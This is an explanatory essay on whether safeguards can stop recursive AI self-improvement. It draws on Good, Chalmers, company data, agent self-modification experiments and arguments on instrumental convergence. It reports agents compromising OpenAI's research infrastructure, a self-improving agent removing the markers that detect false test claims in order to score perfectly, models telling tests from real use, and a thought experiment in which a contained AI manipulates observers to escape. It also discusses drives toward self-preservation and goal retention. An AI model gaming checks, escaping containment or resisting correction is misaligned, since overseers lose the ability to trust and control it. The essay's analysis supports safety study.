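# Can safeguards stop AI systems from improving themselves if researchers do not know the risk?

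## The question and the argument behind it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a more capable AI system, which then builds a more capable one, and so on. In the full sense of the term, this happens without human help. The idea dates from the 1960s and remained theoretical for about half a century. By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work to build their successors, and AI companies were publicly debating whether to let the process run on its own. Safeguards might stop or restrain it, but someone has to install them, and the people who could may not believe in the danger or may not notice when their own system has become dangerous.

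### Models, agents and safeguards

A current AI *model* is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its *weight*, and together the weights determine what the model does with an input. In *training*, an algorithm runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that the developers want and penalising the rest. Because an algorithm sets the weights and nobody designs them, developers can read every number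 in a model and still understand little of how it works.

An *AI agent* is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer on which to run code, and with software that lets it take a step, check the result and choose the next one. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and it works towards it with little supervision. An agent that can write and run code can also write and run the code that trains a model. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes trying this as an ordinary user. He asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could, and from that prompt alone it trained a small model from scratch. When he asked for improvements, it tested a range of them, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that trained it, which is unsurprising given how little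 computing power an ordinary user gets.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or humanity intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. Unforeseen situations are the hard part because developers can only test the situations they think of. A *safeguard* is any measure that people take to prevent, limit or halt a dangerous process. Developers can build one into the model, by training it to refuse certain tasks, or place one around it, by running it on isolated, monitored computers. A government can also impose one on the developer. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) similarly distinguished internal constraints, on what a system values or is able to do, from external constraints, on its relations with people. Alignment is an internal safeguard, and an important question is whether other safeguards can work without it.

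### Good's machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

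Chalmers quotes this passage only as far as the last invention, leaving out the clause about safeguards. That clause is odd because Good expected people to learn from the machine how to control it, which can work only if the machine is already disposed to help them. Good did not treat this condition as a reason to wait, since Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

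A "recursive" procedure takes its own output as its next input. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, gave the example of tracing one's ancestors by finding one's parents, then their parents, and so on. He added that each new AI system might also revise the definition of "better" that it works to, so systems a few generations later could differ greatly from the first.

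Good reasoned about a machine that already surpassed everyone. The question became practical in 2026 because systems short of that standard had become skilled at the separate tasks that make up AI research. Conitzer points to programming, mathematics, tool use and the ability to work coherently for long periods. The AI company Anthropic published internal data in *When AI builds itself* on how far its models were speeding up its own work. Its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March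 2028, but it admitted in the same document that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on safeguards has four premises.

1. A system able to improve itself will do so, or people will make it do so, unless something stops it.
2. A safeguard works only if it is in place before the ability arrives and covers the route that the improvement takes.
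3. The people who would install the safeguard may not know that the ability or the danger is there.
4. A safeguard that holds against a system more capable than its designers needs a system that does not want to defeat it, and producing such a system is the unsolved problem of alignment.

The conclusion is that people cannot rely on safeguards to prevent recursive self-improvement, which is a weaker claim than that safeguards will fail. Premises 2 and 3 together explain why a safeguard may be missing when it is needed, and premise 4 explains why an existing one may not work. Anyone who relies on safeguards has to answer both points, unless premise 1 is false and there is nothing to prevent.

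**Premise 1** is about the step from being able to do something to doing it. Chalmers saw that Good's reasoning needs this step, and used the word "defeater" for anything that keeps an intelligent system from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems. Disasters are defeaters, and so are disinclination and active prevention. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation the likeliest of them. For premise 1 to be false, disinclination would have to be enough by itself, in the machines and in the people who run them. (If "something stops it" included a mere lack of interest, the premise would be true of anything at all.)

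People already disagree on this. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each model at his company xAI "is built by the one before it", and expected full automation by the end of 2027 at the latest, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI has argued for systems that stay within limits, as Mint reported. Conitzer uses a small game to work out when developers would have reason to hold back. Two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a party a benefit of 1, and each process started does expected damage of *r* to both parties. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0.

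Starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other party does. When *r* is below 1, each party therefore does better by starting. Between ½ and 1, this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties start and end up worse off than if neither had. Above 1, starting harms even the party that does it, so a developer who knows this has no reason to go ahead. The result is different if a second process adds no damage to the first, for example because such processes either always end in catastrophe or never do. With *r* above 1, it is then stable for both parties to abstain or for both to start, since a party that expects the other to start does no further damage by joining in and at least collects the benefit. Both versions assume that the players know *r*, but real developers do not, and one who underestimates it may start when the true value is a reason not to.

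**Premise 2** sets requirements for a safeguard's timing and coverage. The timing would not matter if people could still act once the ability had arrived, for example because improvement was slow enough for them to notice it and switch it off. OpenAI intervened late in this way in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that it used for training and paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. The shutdown worked, but the agents did not prevent it, so it does not show that people could stop agents that resisted. Zittrain thinks there might be ways to reverse course even after systems can improve themselves, but he doubts that people would be willing to use them, given what cheap superintelligence would offer.

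Coverage would not matter if every route to improvement depended on something a single safeguard could control, such as the supply of computing power. When a safeguard covers only one route, work can move to another. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent from a larger base, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving some of their work to models outside the restrictions.

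**Premise 3** is only that people *may* not know the risk. It would be false only if a test gave reliable warning early enough to act on and the people in charge believed the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world. It also notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their companies, so human operators may struggle to check that oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be impossible to build the tools that would show people which course they are on.

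People can also fail to know what the danger would be. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The proposals ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities first to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the participants having different outcomes in mind. Some pictured a stronger version of present systems, others pictured machines that run factories and act in the physical world, and others pictured an intelligence whose concepts people could not understand at all.

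Zittrain reports sceptics' fair reply to this last sort of worry, which is that nobody can rebut a problem defined as one that nobody can define. The reply is weaker against the narrower claim that a developer may misjudge its own system, because evidence can support or undermine that claim. Even if premise 3 is true, it need not lead to harm if people install safeguards without waiting to learn the risk.

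In **Premise 4**, a system "wants" a result if its behaviour keeps steering towards that result when circumstances change. The system need not have feelings or a humanlike mind. Chalmers, who uses "values" in a similarly broad sense when writing about machines, conceded that even this might be a kind of anthropomorphism.

The premise is supported by a thought experiment about a strict form of *containment*, meaning safeguards that limit what a system can reach or change, whatever it wants. Chalmers imagined developers who keep an AI inside a simulated world from which nothing can get out. To learn anything from it, they must observe it, and what they observe affects them. A system far more intelligent than its observers, with some knowledge of human psychology, could work out what to show them so that they let it out. Refusing to talk to it would not help if it had read human texts, so the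 developers would also have to keep information about people from getting in. Today's language models fail to meet this condition from the start of training. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wants to escape almost certainly will, though he thought containment had better prospects with earlier and weaker systems.

The premise would be false if some form of containment held regardless of the system's aims, or if a system could leave its safeguards alone without being fully aligned. For instance, a system might accept correction and shutdown, a property known as *corrigibility*, and still have goals that nobody intended. The description of alignment as "unsolved" could also become outdated. OpenAI pursues automated research partly in the hope that it will help solve alignment. Conitzer is doubtful about handing over the whole task, because building the AI that does all later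 alignment research would be the last piece of alignment work that people do, and they would have to get it right themselves. If "more capable" means "able to defeat any safeguard", premise 4 is true by definition and provides no information about actual machines.

### Three readings of "prevent"

The argument's strength depends on what a safeguard is meant to achieve. On the strictest reading, preventing recursive self-improvement means ensuring that no system anywhere builds its successors without people. A single developer or method outside the safeguard would defeat this aim, so the coverage requirement in premise 2 becomes very demanding. Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped, although training runs are far easier to hide than missile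 silos. One company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic says this would mostly change who leads.

A second aim is to slow self-improvement down. Chalmers described a "cautious intelligence explosion" in which the first advanced systems have a strong aversion to creating further systems, and people study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. He called the method "very far from foolproof". If people use the extra time, a safeguard meant only to cause delay can be worth having even if it lets some improvement through.

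On the third reading, improvement continues under human direction, with people choosing the goals, judging the results and keeping the power to halt. OpenAI says that its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Conitzer worries that such control can become a formality. If a judge deciding on bail rarely overrules a simple program that labels a defendant "high-risk", people will find it harder to overrule a superhuman system that endorses an even more capable successor. Premise 4 bears most directly on this third aim, because human direction has to hold after the more capable system exists, whereas a stop that came early enough would never have to hold against one.

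## What counts as self-improvement

A rule against recursive self-improvement has to specify which activities it covers, and AI companies disagree about that. Mint reported that some use the term whenever AI contributes anything to improving a model, while others use it only when AI does the work fully autonomously. OpenAI defines it broadly as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". By that definition, self-improvement was common practice by 2026. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and acknowledges that it has no such system yet. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, uses a definition between these two. It requires a system to make itself meaningfully more capable by improving its own architecture, training process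 or code, and then use the improved version to make further improvements.

*Self-improvement* is any process in which an AI system's own work makes that system, or the *successor* that replaces it, more capable. Self-improvement is *recursive* when each improved system improves the next.

Older writing often pictured a single program that rewrites itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 "seed AI", an entry in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), was an AI designed to understand and modify itself. Nobody can yet read and edit a model's weights as a design, so current systems mostly work on what surrounds the weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists several ways AI takes part in its own improvement, including training on data it generates, adapting the software around it and conducting AI research.

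### Training on the model's own data

Developers have long paid people to write and grade examples for post-training. A model can take over this work in a loop. It first attempts a set of problems, such as mathematics or coding problems. A filter then discards the bad attempts, for instance by comparing answers with known solutions, running the code or having a second model grade the attempts. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the remaining attempts more likely, and the updated model produces the next batch.

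A model can learn from its own output in this way because the filter adds information. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem once in ten attempts. If it makes 1,000 attempts, a perfect filter keeps about 100 correct solutions, and training on them can raise the success rate above one in ten. If the filter lets wrong answers through, training makes those more likely too. If the model never solves a problem, the filter has no correct solutions to keep.

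*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as self-improvement only if it is autonomous and continuous. Autonomy means that the loop runs without people once it has started, though it may use other models and automatic checkers. Continuity means that each round builds on the results of earlier rounds, so a single refinement does not qualify.

Self-improvement also includes cases where a model only selects from existing text. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages, a version of Meta's Llama 3 model rated pages for educational value, and the ratings were used to train a filter. Yang and colleagues report that filtering raised the scores of new models by 12 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 24 percent on ARC, a set of science questions. The Llama model that rated the pages did not improve, so a rule that only stopped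 a model from improving *itself* would miss this case.

Yang and colleagues go further and count a model that corrects its answer during a task, with no change to its weights. If the correction disappears when the task ends, only the answer has improved, so it seems better to count this only when the system keeps the better procedure and uses it on later tasks.

### Rewriting the agent's program

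Developers call the program around an agent's model its *scaffold* or harness. The scaffold determines which instructions the model receives, which tools it can use, how many attempts it makes and how it picks among them. Unlike the weights, the scaffold is ordinary code, so a model that can program can edit it.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early example in 2023, the Self-Taught Optimizer. They started with a short program called the improver. It took another program and a method for scoring it, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to write several better versions, and returned the highest-scoring one. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, scoring each new version by how well it improved other programs. GPT-4 produced improvers that used established search techniques, such as keeping several promising candidates or combining parts of good ones, and later improvers did better on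 test problems. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance got worse from round to round. Zelikman and colleagues did not consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, did the same with a complete coding agent. It keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round, an agent picked from the archive studies records of tasks it failed, proposes a change and edits its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works, it goes into the archive with its score, even if it scored lower than its parent, because further changes to a poor agent sometimes produce a good one.

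On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real bugs in public software projects, the score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, a record of earlier failed attempts, and a step for generating and ranking several solutions. Much of the gain remained when the researchers switched to a different model, so it did not depend entirely on the original one.

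These gains were large for a fixed set of weights, but better models have since exceeded them. Anthropic reports that models now score so high on SWE-bench that the benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish between them, a condition known as *saturation*. The selection process also rewards anything that raises the score. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false claims.

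### Speeding up the code and chips used for training

A model can also make training cheaper or faster, and its developers can use the savings to train a stronger successor. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is one example. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes an automatic test to score each version. Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the versions that score best go into a database that supplies examples for the next proposals.

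One of the programs was a routine for multiplying large tables of numbers, which Gemini's training uses constantly. AlphaEvolve made the routine 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing power, and it simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip.

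Such work takes effect at different times. Google could use the faster routine in its next training run, but a circuit design helps only after a factory has made the chip. Neither changes the model that found it, so any improvement in the AI itself has to wait until somebody trains a new model.

Anthropic tests a similar skill in every Claude model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by a factor of about 3 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by a factor of about 52 in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should expect a real training run to speed up by as much.

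### Doing the research for the next model

AlphaEvolve needs a person to choose the program and write the test, and research involves other work too. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. People there decide what to work on, design experiments, build code and datasets, run the training, analyse the results and communicate them. The company then uses successful ideas to train the next model. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold back the process.

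In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents carried out all the steps between choosing a problem and reporting the result. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

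Conitzer's small test, in which a public AI system trained a language model, is also relevant here, though the result was too weak to count as self-improvement. Conitzer sees the test mainly as evidence that AI can do many of the necessary steps by itself, and agrees that it does not show that AI can come up with radically new ideas. He gives two reasons why this limitation may matter less than it seems. First, researchers sometimes find a good idea by trying many things, which an AI system can also do without tiring. Second, because model size matters so much, an AI system with a company's resources might need only a few improvements in method to train a model larger and stronger than itself.

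### The full loop

In the full loop, AI systems choose the research problems, do the research, and train and deploy a successor, which then does the same. Epoch AI's researchers rate the automation of each task from 0 (AI plays no part) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at the highest level would identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people.

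Reaching level 5 on one task would not close the loop, since a person might still be doing the task before or after it. Which tasks have to reach level 5 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's researchers point out that AI systems may not need to do some things that people do, such as writing a memo to summarise findings for colleagues. They also accept that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, in which case a list of human tasks would not cover the change.

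In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy of the activities that bear on recursive self-improvement. They find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This finding is limited to disclosed systems, and companies use models internally before releasing them and choose what to publish about them.

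Kumari (2026) reported in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. The automated researcher that OpenAI plans to build would still leave people in the loop, so a company that expects recursive self-improvement does not necessarily plan to remove its staff from the process.

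### What the companies' figures measure

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that as of May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before February 2025, the share had been in the low single digits. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders had previously estimated 90 percent or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative, partly because the remaining lines include code generated by other software.

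Claude's share of the code measures who wrote the text. An engineer who describes a change in detail and one who just asks for faster training both add to that share, although the second leaves far more of the thinking to the model. Anthropic says that people still supply the goals, and that Claude is still much worse than they are at choosing which goals are worth pursuing.

In September, Anthropic tried to measure something closer to research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. To measure AI's share of the work, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale. By August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less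 than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was rated as collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

"Leads" is level 4 on the scale, at which AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. The 26 percent therefore includes no unsupervised work, and it does not mean that Claude chose a quarter of the company's research directions. The number also depends on judgement. Epoch AI's researchers call their own ratings "quite subjective", and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The rise since February would be hard to explain by vague categories alone, unless Anthropic also changed how it applied them, but the exact percentage is much less certain.

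OpenAI's announcement of a "research intern", also in September, was about what a system can do, but OpenAI's definition of the term doesn't include a success rate. In OpenAI's October figures, agents working on their own completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a human two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

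OpenAI also reported in September that its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure counts running time, so an agent that works all night on an approach that fails adds as much as one that solves the problem in the same time. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type, high-level planning made up a very small fraction. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

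None of these figures shows where the ideas come from. Sarma and colleagues found that no company systematically reports how much of the improvement in its models traces back to ideas that AI produced. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff, who credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of them. Some pre-training specialists said they had developed solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas. These are recollections by people with an interest in their own contribution, but they are consistent with the small share of planning in the agents' output. None of these figures establishes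 how much the agents speed up research.

### The objection that this is ordinary tool use

Some critics think these figures describe people using tools. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint that researchers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. He thinks attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same division. Some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see something more mundane, in which people direct the work and AI tools help.

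Historical examples support the tool-users. Programmers have long used a compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions, to build the next version of the same compiler. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain older ones. Neither practice led to an intelligence explosion, and a definition that treated them like the full loop would be useless.

The difference is who chooses the change. A compiler translates the code its programmers write and has no role in choosing how to improve the compiler, whereas the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine diagnosed their own failures and decided what to alter. Current practice at AI companies is mixed by this test, since people choose most of the directions but models make a growing share of the choices below that level. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on AI risk, replied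 to the point about creative leaps that companies are now much closer to achieving them.

*The Reality of Recursive Improvement* objects instead that there is no "self" involved. It argues that many specialised tools automate routine tasks across AI development, and that no single entity modifies itself on the way to superintelligence. This is a good description of what Anthropic and OpenAI report, but it offers little reassurance about where the process is heading. The same essay expects research to be comprehensively automated eventually, and if a collection of tools together produced each successor, the improvement would still be recursive.

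### Three hard cases

A model that fixes a bug in its successor's training code counts as improving itself only if the fix makes the successor more capable. Anthropic describes a similar case. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days. A fix like this gets a model finished sooner but doesn't make it better. If the bug had silently scrambled some of the training data, fixing it would have made the successor more capable and would count as self-improvement, though one fix is not recursive.

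OpenAI's broad definition covers both kinds of fix. A rule based on it would forbid them, along with most of the programming at a modern AI company. It would even stop a model from repairing safety software if the repair also sped up development. Exempting small improvements would require someone to estimate the size of each one in advance, and small improvements add up. A 1 percent saving in training time, like AlphaEvolve's, is trivial by itself, but 69 in a row would halve the time.

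In another case, AI does all the work and a person approves every step without understanding it. Conitzer's working group encountered this case, and a variant in which people only keep supplying hardware, when it tried to define recursive self-improvement. Neither process is clearly "fully autonomous" under Anthropic's definition, so a company could comply with a ban on full autonomy by paying someone to approve each step. Epoch AI's scale has a similar weakness, because level 4 includes human approval, and work records may not show whether the person understood what they approved.

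The example is plausible. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. To prevent approval by someone who does not understand the change, a rule could specify what an approver must be able to do, such as explain the change, predict its effect and reject it without first proving that it is dangerous. This rule would forbid the process in the example but allow it with a competent approver. If systems became so advanced that nobody could meet the standard, the rule would ban the process entirely.

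The last case is a model that only gives advice. It edits no code and runs no experiments, so it would not show up in the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic tested such advice on 129 moments from real research sessions, chosen because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

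A researcher who follows a model's advice is carrying out the model's plan by hand, so if the successor is better as a result, this counts as self-improvement. A rule against models editing or running code would still allow it. To forbid it, a company would have to stop its researchers from discussing their work with a model at all, which would be very hard to enforce. Such a ban is necessary if the aim is to prevent AI from contributing to its successors at all. If the aim is instead to slow improvement down or keep it under human direction, advice is fairly safe to permit, because people do the work at their own speed and see every idea before it takes effect.

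## Whether an AI system would try to improve itself

Premise 1 would be true if AI systems improved themselves unprompted. The usual reason for expecting this is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. For example, someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to found a hospital both have a reason to earn money. Greater ability might similarly help AI systems achieve many different goals.

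### The convergence argument

In an early version of the argument, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems will have a "drive" to improve themselves, meaning a tendency that is present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The argument applies to any system that chooses the actions it expects to serve its goal best, whatever its design. Most actions have passing effects, but a change to the system's own software or hardware affects everything it does afterwards. For example, a chess program that finds a faster way to search positions will play every later game better.

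The same permanence makes self-modification risky for the system. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro pointed out that a change that subtly altered the system's goal would also last, so the system would behave badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. Omohundro therefore expected systems to study themselves and make their goals explicit before changing anything.

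Developers might try to make a system averse to modifying itself. Omohundro thought that a capable system would find ways around this aversion, for instance by building a second agent to do the forbidden computation. This is a good objection if the aversion is narrow, such as an aversion to editing a particular piece of code. A system averse to gaining ability by any route would have no reason to look for a way around, but developers would have to know how to instil such a broad preference.

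The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized Omohundro's idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in almost any situation, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include survival, keeping its present goals, resources, better technology and cognitive enhancement. Cognitive enhancement helps because an agent that reasons better makes better decisions.

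Bostrom attached conditions to the argument that an AI system would try to improve itself. Intelligence takes time and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own. An agent may also stop needing intelligence it already has, as the sea squirt larva does when it attaches itself permanently to a rock and digests part of its own brain. Bostrom thought the case for enhancement was strongest for an agent with fairly unlimited goals that could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it preferred. Later statements of the argument often omit such conditions. For example, according to *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter probably helps with any goal.

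### What the formal model proves

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proved a version of the thesis for a simplified world made of separate regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions need resources, such as energy or machines, and some produce them. The agent's *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that reflects how much the agent prefers it. In this model, the number is the sum of the values of each region's final state, and the agent follows the plan that makes this sum largest.

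Suppose that the agent does not care what happens in one region, and that it can extract resources there without using up any that it already has. Let *u* be the highest value it can achieve in the other regions without those resources. If the resources would allow a plan worth more than *u* there, every optimal plan takes them. If the agent does care about the region, and the region's best and worst states differ in value by Δ, it still takes the resources whenever they allow a plan worth more than *u* + Δ elsewhere. For example, an agent that could achieve 100 without the resources and 130 with them would take them if Δ were 20, but the theorem does not determine whether it would take them if Δ were 40.

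Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue clearly that such agents would seek resources, but their argument gives weaker support for self-improvement. They suggest modelling computing power as a resource that lets the agent act more often than once every hundred turns, and admit that this is crude. Their agent stands outside the world it acts on and its utility function never changes, so gaining ability cannot damage its goal. The model therefore leaves out the danger that Omohundro thought would make systems hesitate. It also assumes that the agent can always find the best plan, which no real system can do.

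### Gallow's test with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked whether rationality by itself would lead an agent to seek the things on Bostrom's list. He first distinguished what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take most of their time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible should not improve itself first, since that would delay the milk.

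Gallow then imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. Sia's desires assign a number to every complete way the world could turn out, and Gallow treats these numbers as random. He makes three assumptions about them:

- The expected number is the same for every outcome.
- The number is as likely to be a given amount above this expected value as the same amount below it.
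- Learning the numbers for some outcomes reveals nothing about the others.

Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Gallow proved that for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. If its only options are to improve itself or stay as it is, it is therefore equally likely to prefer either.

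Some biases do appear when Sia has more options or will make further choices later. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. For this result, Gallow also assumes that the numbers follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every outcome. If an act has one certain outcome, its expected utility has that same spread. If it has four equally likely outcomes, good and bad ones partly cancel out, and the spread is half as large (the square root of 4 × ¼²). When there are three or more acts to choose from, those with a wider spread are more likely to have the highest expected utility. They are also more likely to have the lowest, but that doesn't affect Sia's choice.

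Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. Keeping them lets Sia get whichever of two outcomes it now prefers, while changing them allows only one outcome. If the values of all three outcomes follow the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times out of three. For the same reason, Sia is biased towards acts that leave it more choices later.

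Gallow found no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. Sia cannot know what it will choose once its thinking has changed, so enhancement seems to leave more to chance, which counts against it. If enhancement might also change Sia's desires, the bias towards keeping them counts against it too. Enhancement could still be attractive if it opened up more choices, but this would depend on the decision Sia faced.

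This result depends heavily on how Gallow chooses Sia's desires. The desires cover complete histories of the world, including Sia's own actions, so Sia is as likely to value a pointless movement as a finished task. But the convergence argument is about agents that want some result and act in order to get it. Gallow's examples also contain no act that makes Sia better at getting what it wants later, which is the main reason an agent would enhance itself. He assumes random desires for the sake of argument, and accepts that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task.

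Gallow shows that intelligence and rationality are not enough to make an agent try to improve itself. The agent also needs goals that concern results in the world and are demanding enough to make extra ability worth the effort of gaining it. Bostrom's strongest case already included such goals. Whether trained models have them is an empirical question, and Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what future systems will desire, if anything.

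### Salib's case for a reluctant AI

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib accepts the standard argument that advanced AI endangers people and applies it to AI systems themselves. He argues that a system able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable one, including its own successor, and would probably recognise this. He uses "fear" as a metaphor for how a system would act. He also argues that several such systems could cooperate to prevent improvement.

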